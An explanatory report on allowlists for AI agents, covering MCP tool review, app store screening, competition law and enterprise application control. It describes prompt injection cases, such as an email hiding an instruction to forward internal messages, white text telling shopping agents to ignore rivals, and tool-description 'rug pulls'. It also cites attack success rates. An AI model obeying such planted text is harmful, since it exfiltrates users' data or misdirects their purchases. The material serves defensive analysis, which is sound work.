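# Platform allowlists for AI agents: safety, oversight and competition

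## What an allowlist for AI agents is

An allowlist is a list of approved things, and anything not on it is refused. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows. Administrators use allowlists to decide which programs may run on office computers. Companies now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks for a user, such as buying, booking or editing files.

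Suppose an office manager asks the agent on her phone to find printer toner for under 80 dollars, order it from a shop the firm already uses and pay with the company card. The phone maker decides whether to let that agent read the screen and open the shop's app or to reserve those abilities for its own assistant. To compare prices, the agent needs a tool, meaning an outside function or service it can call, and the agent's developer may offer only the tools in its own directory. The employer may have approved one agent for work accounts and banned the rest. The shop can block agents from its website, as Amazon has done, and the bank can decline a payment that software initiated. If any one of them refuses, the manager has to finish the task herself.

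### Two directions of control

The phone maker, the shop and the bank use their lists to decide which agents to admit. The developer's directory lists the tools an agent may use. An employer often chooses both an agent for its staff and the tools that agent can access.

The direction of screening affects who runs the risk and who loses business. A shop that screens agents protects its own servers and customers and shuts out some agent makers, while a developer that screens tools protects its users and their data and shuts out some tool makers. In both cases, the list comes with rules for getting on it, staying on it, being removed and appealing, which together form an admission regime.

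A blocklist, by contrast, names what to refuse and admits everything else. TechTarget's *Allowlisting vs blocklisting* explains that an unlisted program gets no access under an allowlist and full access under a blocklist. An allowlist therefore protects better against unknown threats, but every new product needs approval first. One entry in the NIST glossary pairs "default deny" with a clear and timely process for adding exceptions. Whether a small firm's new agent gets access depends largely on that process.

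Permissions, by contrast, come from the user, who usually grants them for one agent and one kind of data and can withdraw them. They matter only once the platform has admitted the agent. The manager, for example, cannot give an agent access to her calendar if the phone will not connect the two. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, build an economic model of who should decide whether software may do for a user what she may already do in her own account. They consider giving that power to the platform, giving it to the user, or setting up a certification regime, under which a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated once the agent has met set conditions. Google has planned a certification scheme for rival assistants on Android.

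Monitoring begins once a platform has admitted the agent or tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026) surveys defences for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to the tools that "MCP servers" offer. One product it covers, MCP-Scan, reads tool descriptions and settings before the agent runs. Another, MCP-Defender, monitors live traffic between the agent and its tools and blocks what looks malicious.

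### The harms, and when they show

Six harms recur in the case for allowlists. A check before admission can catch some part of each, and none of them completely.

| Harm | What a check before admission can find | What appears only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools | Hostile code or instructions present on the day of the check | Changes the maker slips in after approval |
| Prompt injection | How easily an agent gives in to known attacks | The hostile text itself, in a web page, file or email |
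| Impersonation | Who runs the agent, and a means of proving it | A copycat using the agent's name, or a stolen credential |
| Fraud | The provider's legal identity and past record | A particular false order or stolen card |
| Overload | The request limits a provider promises to keep | The traffic its agents really send |
| Loss of accountability | A named company that answers for the agent | Whether its records can settle a disputed order |

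Reviewing tools before listing them can catch some malicious ones, but a maker can change a tool after it is approved. An MCP server describes each tool to the agent in ordinary language, and a hostile maker can write instructions to the agent into that description. A scanner has a fair chance of finding them during review. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the "rug pull", in which a server passes review with harmless descriptions and its operator then replaces them or sends the agent's requests to a different machine. The software that connected agents to these servers did not alert users to the change. Similar problems have occurred outside MCP. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a paper about a marketplace where malicious skills (packaged instructions for agents) have been a concern, cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's Alexa that found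 weak vetting and back-end changes after approval. A platform can freeze the approved description and require a new review if it changes, but a maker who runs the tool on its own server can alter the code without changing the description.

Scanners also check only the tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 recorded agent sessions. The study had to leave out another 2,068 because they had no MCP server to scan. In those sessions, material had reached the agent through files, web pages, stored memory or the user's own messages. The study also tested an off-the-shelf rule engine that monitors agents at runtime. The engine caught every malicious session, but only because it raised an alarm on the harmless ones too.

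Prompt injection uses those other routes. It is text hidden in content an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. For the shopping agent, a similar instruction could be in a product review on a website that every list approves.

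Prompt injection has no complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Engineers solved SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. A blocklist of known bad phrases also fails, because attackers can reword an instruction without limit.

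How often the attack works depends heavily on the agent and the test. Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted hostile text in the files, settings and terminal output that agents encountered during 40 long computing tasks. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, some of them old and small, and rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. On a subset of especially effective attacks, separate filtering models cut the success rate from 58.2% to about 44%, while warnings added to the agent's instructions cut it to 14.3%.

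The best recent figures are much lower. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Against the strongest model from another developer, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time. Even at a 0.1% success rate, an attacker who sent the same email to a thousand inboxes would get one agent to obey on average. Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

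So a platform can sensibly test agents for resistance before admitting them, and the tests would show a wide gap between good agents and bad ones, but it cannot certify an agent as immune. David C advises designers to assume that some hostile text will get through, and to use ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do. A list of permitted tools is one such limit. It does not prevent an injection, but it reduces the harm that follows. For example, an agent with no payment tool cannot pay a thief, whatever it has read.

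Preventing the remaining harms depends mostly on knowing whose agent is visiting. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that an unidentified agent using a customer's valid login looks the same to a website as a malicious bot. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose credentials that tie an agent's actions to a person or company who can be held accountable. Overload depends more on how much traffic agents generate. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor, though most automated load still comes from programs collecting training data for AI models.

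### When the gatekeeper also competes

A gatekeeper is a firm that controls others' access to users. Many gatekeepers now sell their own agents, which may lead to what competition law calls self-preferencing and foreclosure. Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own product better than rivals that depend on it, for instance when a phone maker's assistant can open every app and an outside one can open only three. Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of a market, or raising their costs until they cannot compete. Even without a ban, a slow review or a fee that only outsiders pay may be enough to foreclose rivals.

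Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict independent agents however they can, because an agent that compares shops and carries a user's data between services weakens the platform's hold on that user. They concede that a platform's own agent may be more convenient and have better security practices. Cases can be hard to judge because, as Zhang and Xu state, the same technical restriction can serve both safety and exclusion. A phone maker that keeps outside agents from reading the screen protects passwords and also protects its own assistant from competition, and it may intend both.

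A company can use injected text against its competitors. *Agentic AI*, a 2026 note by Prompers, Ford and colleagues from the law firm Linklaters, describes a supplier that hides white text on a white page telling shopping agents to ignore competing offers. They argue that this could count as foreclosure or self-preferencing if the supplier is dominant in its market.

Since motive is hard to prove, lawyers often look at whether the restriction fits the harm. Pattison and colleagues use the standard legal test of proportionality. A restriction must be suited to its stated aim, no milder measure must be able to achieve that aim, and the restriction's drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. For example, a shop whose servers slow down under agent traffic might ban all agents. The ban would reduce the load, so it is suited to the aim. If a cap on requests per minute would work as well, the ban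 is unnecessary and fails the test. If no cap would work, the shop still has to show that faster pages are worth what its customers lose. If the shop exempts its own agent, which sends just as much traffic, the stated aim starts to look like a pretext.

Pattison and colleagues accept load, fraud, safety and the privacy of third parties as legitimate grounds, but not lock-in or speculative worries. They ask for evidence about the kind of agent in question, which may come from incidents or adversarial tests. Their proposal differs considerably from current US law. They note that under the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, a firm has no general duty to aid its competitors.

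EU law imposes more duties on a dominant firm. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection scrutiny* (2026), expects the *Android Auto* judgment to set the benchmark. Google had kept an electric-car charging app off its in-car system while its own Maps and Waze ran there. The EU Court of Justice held, in essence, that Google had to make the app work, because Google had built the system for outside apps as well as its own and the refusal could hold back a potential competitor. It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond such facts. Platforms can argue that outside agents create security and privacy risks, and that forced access weakens the incentive to build platforms. Hogan Lovells advises them to be ready to show that any limit on access is objectively justified, proportionate and well documented.

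### Errors in both directions

A gatekeeper acting in perfect good faith would still make mistakes. It can admit a harmful product, and it can refuse a harmless one. Zhang and Xu show how pressing down on the first error pushes up the second. Their basic model lets the certifier see an agent's true risk $K$ without error, but they then extend it to the more realistic case in which the certifier gets only a noisy reading. If the published limit is $\bar{K}$ and the certifier wants to be sure with probability $p^*$ that the reading falls within it, the agent must in fact satisfy

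$$K \le \bar{K} - F^{-1}(p^*),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the measurement error. Say the limit is 0.03, the error is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the certifier wants 95% confidence. The working limit drops to about 0.014. An agent with a true risk of 0.02 meets the published standard and gets refused.

Better measurement would narrow that gap, but no limit removes both errors. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification did better than leaving the decision to the platform or to the user only when the limit fell within about 17% of the range they tried. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the 17% is not an estimate for any real market. The general pattern still seems right, because too lax a standard lets the risks through and too strict a one leaves agents as excluded as they were before.

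Wrongly admitting a harmful agent is also easier to notice than wrongly refusing a harmless one, because victims complain, while users do not miss a product they never tried. A cautious gatekeeper will therefore lean towards refusal even if it has no rival product, and one that has a rival product gains from refusing more. For remedies, Zhang and Xu pair wrongful admission with monitoring, liability and suspension, and wrongful refusal with appeal and a fresh review.

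Five questions help to establish, for any particular allowlist, which error is likelier and who pays for it.

1. Who decides? A bank that must refund stolen money has different reasons for caution from a phone maker that wants its own assistant used.
2. What does the decider check? It may be the provider's identity, the code, the agent's behaviour under attack, or little more than a signed contract. It also matters whether the check happens again after an update.
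3. What harm does the evidence show the restriction to prevent? A plausible danger is weaker evidence than recorded incidents, and incidents are weaker than a fall in their number after the restriction came in.
4. Does the decider sell a rival product? If so, does that product pass through the same check?
5. What can a refused applicant do? Zhang and Xu would require published standards, refusals based on evidence and a right of appeal. Without them a refused firm may never learn whether it failed a safety test or was simply unwelcome.

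## App store review at Apple and Google

Apple and Google opened their app stores in 2008, long before AI agents came to phones. Agents now usually reach phones as apps and go through the same review as other apps. In most countries, ordinary iPhone users can install apps only from the App Store. Android users can also install apps from other stores or directly from websites, so researchers can compare apps distributed through Google's store with those distributed outside it.

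### From enrolment to removal

Suppose a small firm has built the office manager's shopping agent and wants to offer it on both kinds of phone. To enrol as a developer, it must first pay a fee and prove its identity. Apple rejected more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google also verifies identities, and it requires anyone with a new personal account to test their first app with at least a dozen people for two weeks before publishing it.

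The firm then uploads the app with a description, a privacy statement and usually a login for the reviewer. Software examines the app first. Apple's systems compare it with other apps, look for malicious patterns and flag odd changes in updates, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful cases. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and its human reviewers now use generative AI models to find complex malicious patterns. Google's programming tools now also warn developers about improper permissions or broken privacy links before they submit the app.

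When Apple rejects an app, it cites the guideline that the app breaks. The developer can fix the problem and resubmit, argue with the reviewer, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Since 2020, Apple has let bug fixes for apps already in the store go through even if the app breaks a guideline, unless the violation is a legal or safety matter.

Both companies keep checking apps after approving them, and either can remove an app or close the developer's account. Google's built-in scanner, Play Protect, can also warn users about a harmful app on their phones or block it, even if it came from outside Google's store. Developers contest a removal by appealing to the company that ordered it.

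### What the yearly figures count

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* covers every stage of this process. Google's review of the same year gives totals for blocked apps and banned accounts but none for submissions or appeals, so readers cannot calculate a rejection rate from it.

| 2025 | Apple App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | not given |
| Stopped before publication | 2,093,244 submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
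| Approved after an earlier rejection | 387,087 | not given |
| Apps removed after publication | 166,899 | not given |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 | not given |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 | not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | over 80,000 |

Apple rejected 23% of the submissions it reviewed. It counts an app that fails three times as three submissions, while Google counts apps rather than submissions.

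Most of Apple's rejections had little to do with danger. About 1.35 million cited the Performance section of the guidelines, which covers problems such as crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. Another 283,820 cited the Business section, nearly twice as many as the 151,159 that cited Safety. The Safety figure can both overstate and understate the number of dangerous apps, because that section includes offensive content, while Apple files privacy breaches under Legal and hidden features under Performance. Apple's separate breakdown by problem is more useful. It lists over 443,000 submissions with privacy violations, over 371,000 that were spam, copies or otherwise misleading, and over 22,000 with hidden or undocumented features. The last group is closest to what a security engineer would look for, and it makes up about 1% of rejections.

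Even a count of only the malicious apps rejected would not measure how much harm review prevented. That would require knowing how many people would have installed each app, what it would have done to them, and whether the phone's own defences would have stopped it. A fraudster who resubmits the same app ten times adds ten rejections to the count, but rejecting them prevents at most one fraud. The count also omits apps that reviewers wrongly approved.

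Totals of blocked or rejected apps can easily mislead. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, and BusinessGhana's *Google says its AI systems helped deter Play Store malware in 2025* describes Google's explanation that its defences are discouraging attackers. That may be right. But the new checks before submission would also lower the count, since a developer who fixes a bad permission early never gets blocked for it. A scanner that had become worse at detecting bad apps would lower it too. Apple's rejections can rise simply because developers submit more apps, and submissions did rise from about 7.7 million in 2024, a surge that Apple attributes to AI programming tools.

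The removals give a better idea of what review misses. In 2025 Apple took down nearly 59,000 apps that had passed as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit financial fraud, more than a third of all its removals. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) mentions the Freecash app as a recent removal for this tactic. Rug pulls in MCP servers use the same tactic, and here it got past perhaps the best-funded app review anywhere. Apple does not say how long these apps stayed up or how much their users lost. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) adds that deceptive apps still sometimes get past the reviewers.

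Nearly all the other removals were for different kinds of fraud or part of a clean-up that removed 72,271 outdated apps. Governments demanded 2,045 removals, of which Russia demanded 1,213. When one company controls the only way to install apps on a phone, a government that wants an app removed needs to pressure only that company.

Apple restored 1.6% of the removed apps and 4.9% of the closed accounts that developers appealed. Apple says most of these cases involved fraud or illegality. The low rates are consistent with that explanation, but also with an appeals body that rarely overrules its colleagues, and only an outsider who rechecked a sample of cases could tell the difference. EU law gives developers another way to complain, but few use it. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints about removals and closed accounts in the year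 to July 2025, which took about four days on average to handle.

### Harmful apps by source

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed sources shows the value of review better than any count of rejections. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, used records from a security company's software on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The records showed which apps were on each device and, for most apps, which program had installed them. The study counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. About 40% of the unwanted files were malware, and the rest were nuisances such as aggressive advertising software.

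| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the source's app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Kotzias and colleagues conclude that other stores are on average five times riskier than Play. That ratio counts each app file once, regardless of how many people installed it. The first two columns allow a comparison by installs. Other stores had 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted ones, while Play had 87.2% and 67.5%, so an install from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. Manual installs, where the app's original source is unknown, were nearly 20 times as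 likely to be unwanted as installs from Play.

Play still delivered two thirds of all unwanted installs because most apps come from there. The figures also understate unwanted installs from every source, since antivirus reports existed for only 13% of the app files and the study treated the rest as harmless. The comparison is also observational. Someone looking for a pirated game is more likely to go outside Play and more likely to accept a risky file, so some of the gap comes from differences in users and the apps they want rather than from Google's review.

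Differences between the other stores matter more for competition policy. Unwanted files made up 0.7% of installs from Amazon's store and 0.9% from the phone maker Vivo's, close to Play's 0.6%, but 11.7% from Huawei's and 10.5% from the Iranian store Bazaar. Other companies' stores can therefore come close to Google's record, which supports the case for careful review and weakens the case for having only one reviewer.

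A company that screens outsiders' software does not necessarily hold its own to the same standard. Programs that manufacturers and carriers had put on phones, often with system rights that kept users from removing them, made 0.4% of all installs but 6% of unwanted ones. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that advertisers paid for many of these unwanted installs.

Google reports that in 2025 Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play and blocked 266 million risky attempts to install apps from browsers, messaging apps and similar sources. When Google announced identity checks for developers outside Play in August 2025, it said it had found over 50 times more malware from such sources than on Play. The 2019 data also found more malware outside Play, but Google has an interest in that result, and the 50-fold figure is hard to compare with the earlier multiples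 because its method is unpublished.

### Browser extensions that Google caught late

With the right permissions, a Chrome browser extension can read and change the pages its user visits, which makes it closer to an agent's tool than most phone apps are. Google checks extensions before and after listing them in the Chrome Web Store. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected data from the store every day for four years, up to March 2024. Their dataset contains 366,617 extensions and the labels Google attaches to those it takes down.

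Extensions that Google labelled as malware had stayed in the store for a median of 282 days after the release of the offending version. For policy violations, the median was 743 days. Google removed only 13% of the offending extensions within a month. These figures exclude malware that Google never found.

Moreno and colleagues also built a program that groups extensions by behavior. In each group, they looked for the first extension that Google had removed and counted the similar ones that appeared later. These later extensions made up 86% of the extensions in groups with a removal, and 17,021 members of those groups were still in the store at the end of the study. Google apparently did not compare new submissions with extensions it had already removed, although Apple now uses AI to look for similar apps.

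The 86% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions just put a wallpaper on the browser's new tab page. Google banned such repetitive extensions only in June 2021, so some of them may have broken no rule when they appeared. The malware label is also unreliable. Two groups of nearly identical wallpaper extensions contain 1,077 of the 5,647 extensions that Google labelled malware, but a manual check of a sample found no meaningful difference in behaviour from others that Google had removed for minor violations. The 282-day median therefore partly reflects wallpaper extensions, though it is still a long time for a dangerous extension to collect passwords. Marketplaces for agent skills, such as ClawHub, have the same problem of finding malicious add-ons among thousands of easily made copies.

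VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, had no record of 95% of the extensions that Google called malware. Another 3% were on record, but no engine had flagged them. Kotzias and colleagues relied on the same service for Android, which is one more reason to treat their rates as a minimum.

### What human review adds, according to the Epic court

The game company Epic sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed Epic's game *Fortnite* from the App Store (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). At the 2021 trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide how much Apple's control over distribution contributes to the iPhone's security. She distinguished security in a narrow sense, protection from malware, from a broad sense that includes fraud, privacy, piracy and objectionable content.

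Much of the narrow kind of security comes from the phone's operating system, which confines each app to its own data regardless of who reviewed it or where the user got it. Gonzalez Rogers found that central distribution with human review adds some protection, mainly against social engineering, in which an app tricks its user instead of breaking through the phone's defences. A fake banking app that asks for a password may contain no hostile code for a scanner to find, but a human reviewer can notice that its developer is not the bank. Epic had tried to belittle app review with internal Apple messages, including one in which the head of a fraud team compared it to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight, but she accepted that review also improves security in the broad sense.

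Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that review requires a single store. Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to sell elsewhere, as its software chief, Craig Federighi, confirmed in court. Apple replied that the Mac, whose users can install software from anywhere, has more malware than Apple finds acceptable, and that an iPhone is a more tempting target because it holds more personal data and its owner carries it everywhere. The comparison with the Mac did not convince her. Federighi had earlier testified that he had no data on the relative rates of malware, and she suspected him of exaggerating for the trial.

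Apple won on Epic's antitrust claims, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that result in 2023. The appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple's restrictions. It ruled for Apple partly because Epic, which had proposed a lighter check as the alternative, had not shown how that check could include human review and still pay Apple for its work and technology. The finding on human review rests on testimony and expert opinion, and neither side could point to a measured fall in fraud.

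### Notarisation

Apple uses a lighter check than App Store review, called notarisation, for most Mac software distributed outside its store, and has required it since 2019. The developer uploads the program, Apple's computers scan it for malware, and Apple issues a digital ticket that the Mac checks for before opening the program for the first time. If the program later turns out to be harmful, Apple can revoke the ticket. Apple does not ask what the program costs or how the developer takes payment.

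A scan alone has the weakness that Gonzalez Rogers identified. In August 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarised a well-known piece of malware disguised as an Adobe Flash Player update. The disguise deceived people, and no one at Apple had looked at the malware before it was approved. Apple revoked the approval, but the attackers soon returned with newly notarised versions.

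Apple brought notarisation to the iPhone in March 2024, when it had to allow other app stores under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties for gatekeepers. The iPhone version includes human review. Apple checks that the app is what it claims to be, works, contains no malware and does not take personal data without the user's knowledge. The App Store's payment rules and most of its content rules do not apply. In February 2025, for example, Apple notarised Hot Tub, a pornography app, for the rival store AltStore PAL, although it bans such apps from its own store and publicly objected to this one.

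The arrangement resolves part of the Ninth Circuit's doubt, since Apple now runs a safety check with human reviewers for apps it does not sell. But Apple has not always kept safety review separate from its business interests. In July 2024 it used the process to reject Epic's app store because the buttons looked too much like the App Store's, then approved the store after Epic complained publicly. Under its 2024 terms, Apple also charged developers €0.50 for each first annual install above one million, even when users got the app from another store. A developer with three million first annual installs would have owed €1 million a year, even if its app earned nothing.

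A US court set stricter limits on Google in Epic's separate case against the company. Its October 2024 injunction requires Google to distribute rival app stores through Play, but lets Google screen those stores and their apps for safety, with measures comparable to those it uses for Play. If someone challenges a requirement, Google must prove that it is strictly necessary and narrowly tailored, and any screening fee must reflect Google's actual costs. This is close to the proportionality test that Pattison and colleagues want for AI agents.

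Google is also extending identity checks to developers who never use Play. It planned to open verification to all of them in 2026, with a special account that lets students and hobbyists distribute apps to a limited number of devices without meeting the full requirements. Verification identifies who made an app without restricting its price or content, but it gives Google some control over software that previously didn't need its permission.

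### Commissions and steering

Steering means telling customers inside an app that they can pay elsewhere, often for less. Disputes over steering matter to agent makers because they owe commissions on App Store sales, a cost the platform's own assistant does not bear. A rival company that sells a 20-dollar agent subscription through the App Store at the standard 30 percent rate pays Apple 6 dollars.

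Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple in 2021 to let US developers direct users to purchase options outside their apps. Apple eventually allowed this but charged 12 to 27% on purchases made through outside links, which left developers little better off after they paid another company to process the payments. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025), it also held that Apple deserves some payment for intellectual property that directly serves these purchases, and it told Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider the amount. The court ruled out any commission for the security and privacy features that Apple provides on outside links (iClarified, 2025).

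Apple has since asked for 15% from standard apps, 10% from subscription renewals and members of certain partner programmes, and 5% from small businesses (MacRumors, *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside*, 2026). A fee covering only the direct cost of allowing the links would be zero. Epic responded that the proposal goes far beyond what the Ninth Circuit permits (9to5Mac, 2026). The two sides are still exchanging documents, and *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games* (Levytam, 2026) gives 8 December as Apple's deadline for handing over a sample of those it had withheld. Apple currently collects nothing on US purchases made through these links.

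The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027, according to the docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026). The Court will consider only whether a company can be held in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not address the conduct at issue. Its ruling could end the ban on fees, but it will not settle whether Apple's review justifies a commission. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) expects a decision in 2027. It also says that most of the dispute in Google's case is over. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, Google introduced a tiered fee model, and in July 2026 the two sides withdrew a request to change the injunction further.

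The European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros in April 2025 for breaking the DMA's rule on steering. Apple appealed, and in June 2025 it allowed more steering under new fees and said it would replace its charge per install with a 5% commission on digital sales. On 18 August 2026, Apple announced further changes for apps in the EU. In March 2025, the Commission also reached a preliminary view that Google Play's restrictions on steering break the DMA.

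### Apps that contain agents or write software

Apple and Google designed their app reviews without agents in mind, and the rules that affect agents most are about code. Apple's guidelines forbid an app to download or run code that adds or changes features after review. The rule is meant to stop an app from passing review as, say, a puzzle game and then becoming a fraud, but it also covers apps that write software on request, because no reviewer has seen the program the user is about to run. Apple makes a narrow exception for apps that teach programming, provided the user can see and edit all the code. Google Play also bans downloaded executable code, but it exempts code with only indirect access to Android's functions, such as a script inside a web page. An app that builds small web tools for its user can therefore comply with Google's rule fairly easily.

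Apple has a separate guideline for chatbots, plug-ins and small programs that run inside an app but aren't part of the reviewed file. The app's developer is responsible for all of them. The developer must give Apple an index of them, get Apple's permission before giving them access to the phone's functions, and ask the user each time before sharing data with one. The firm with the shopping agent must therefore keep its own allowlist inside Apple's, and is responsible for any problems caused by the tools on it.

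In November 2025 Apple added a rule requiring apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and to get explicit permission first. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results without leaving the app.

None of these rules requires a minimum level of resistance to prompt injection, and such a requirement would be hard to enforce through the current app review process. An agent's model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change it, like a remotely hosted tool, without changing the app file that Apple or Google approved.

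An agent approved for an app store still needs the operating system's permission to control other apps. Google plans to use a certification scheme to decide which rival assistants get that permission on Android.

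## Allowlists inside organisations

Employers used allowlists for ordinary programs long before AI agents. Under application control, a computer runs a program only if it matches a rule the employer has set. Antivirus software works from a blocklist instead, so it often misses malware written for a single target. Most employers don't sell software that competes with what they block, so their main motive for application control is fairly clearly security.

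### How a computer recognises an approved program

Each rule checks some property of the program's file. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), which NIST published as Special Publication 800-167, compares the options. The most exact is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the rule admits one version of one program, whatever its name or location. Hash rules also take the most work to maintain, because every patch produces a new hash. The updated program may not run until the administrator adds the new hash, and staff can still run the old version, with its known security holes, until she deletes the old one.

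A publisher rule checks the file's digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The administrator needs to update the list only when the organisation takes on a new supplier or a supplier changes its signing key. But the rule allows everything that supplier has signed, including old versions with known flaws and products the employer never wanted. To narrow this, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, requires the rule to match the product's name as well as the publisher's. Publisher rules cannot cover unsigned software.

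Path rules are the easiest to maintain because they permit everything in a given folder, and a patched program normally stays in the same folder. Their security depends on restricting what can be saved there, since malware can run from any approved folder where it can save itself. ASD's sample rules for Windows therefore approve the main Windows folder but exclude several subfolders, such as those for temporary files and scheduled tasks.

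ASD rejects rules that check only a file's name, because an attacker can give a malicious file any name. Sedgewick and colleagues consider combining signatures and hashes the most accurate approach, but warn that it can be very burdensome. ASD's *Application control*, a model configuration for Windows workstations, combines hash, publisher and path rules.

Several features reduce the work of building and maintaining an allowlist. An administrator can build the first list by scanning a freshly installed computer, then run the software in audit mode, which logs unlisted programs without blocking them. The administrator can also name a trusted updater, and the software automatically adds the updater's files to the list. However, an attacker who takes over the updater can add files too. Even with these features, Sedgewick and colleagues expect organisations to need dedicated staff, and they consider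 application control generally impractical for home offices and small firms that do not manage their computers centrally.

None of these rules controls what an approved program does once it is running. Attackers exploit this by "living off the land", or using programs that came with the computer and that most allowlists include by default. ASD's remedy is to add Microsoft's published blocklist of its own programs that attackers misuse. Scripts are another weak point because some products can only permit or block a whole scripting language, not individual scripts. This matters more with coding agents, which write and run scripts as part of their normal work. If the employer has approved the program that runs the scripts, it has in effect approved whatever the agent writes.

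### The Essential Eight and the evidence behind it

Application control is one of ASD's Essential Eight, a set of basic defences that also includes patching, backups and multi-factor authentication. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which the agency updates regularly, sets out three levels of implementation above Level Zero, which describes organisations with serious weaknesses.

| Level | Attackers it addresses | Where application control applies | Further requirements |
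|---|---|---|---|
| One | Opportunists with widely available tools | User profiles and temporary folders on workstations | None |
| Two | Attackers who invest more time in a target and in their tools | All folders on workstations and internet-facing servers | Microsoft's blocklist of misused programs, a yearly check of the rules, central logs |
| Three | Adaptive attackers who rely little on public tools | Internal servers as well | An allowlist for drivers, a blocklist of vulnerable drivers, analysis of logs from workstations and all servers |

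Level One starts with the folders where downloads and email attachments are usually saved. Level Three requires much more, but ASD warns that even this will not stop an attacker who is willing to spend enough time and money. Organisations can make exceptions at any level, but they should document, formally approve and regularly review them.

ASD is phasing out the Essential Eight and its maturity ladder. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reported the plan in June 2026, and on 15 October ASD launched the replacement, called the Essentials, with separate chapters for office systems, industrial equipment and cloud services. ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition. Under the Essentials, organisations will report their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*.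 The Queensland Government had already found the maturity levels too inflexible, and in its *Essential Eight guideline* it tells agencies to assess how effective each control is instead.

There is little measured evidence that application control works, even though it is widely recommended. Sedgewick and colleagues say it can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware, but they give no infection rates. ASD bases the maturity model on its extensive experience of responding to incidents, testing systems and studying attackers, but outsiders can't check that experience.

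ASD's best-known estimate, from the early 2010s, is that application control, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrator accounts would together have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it had responded to. The estimate does not separate the effect of application control from that of the other three measures. It is also a judgement made after the event by the agency that recommends the measures, and the attackers might have tried another route if the first had failed.

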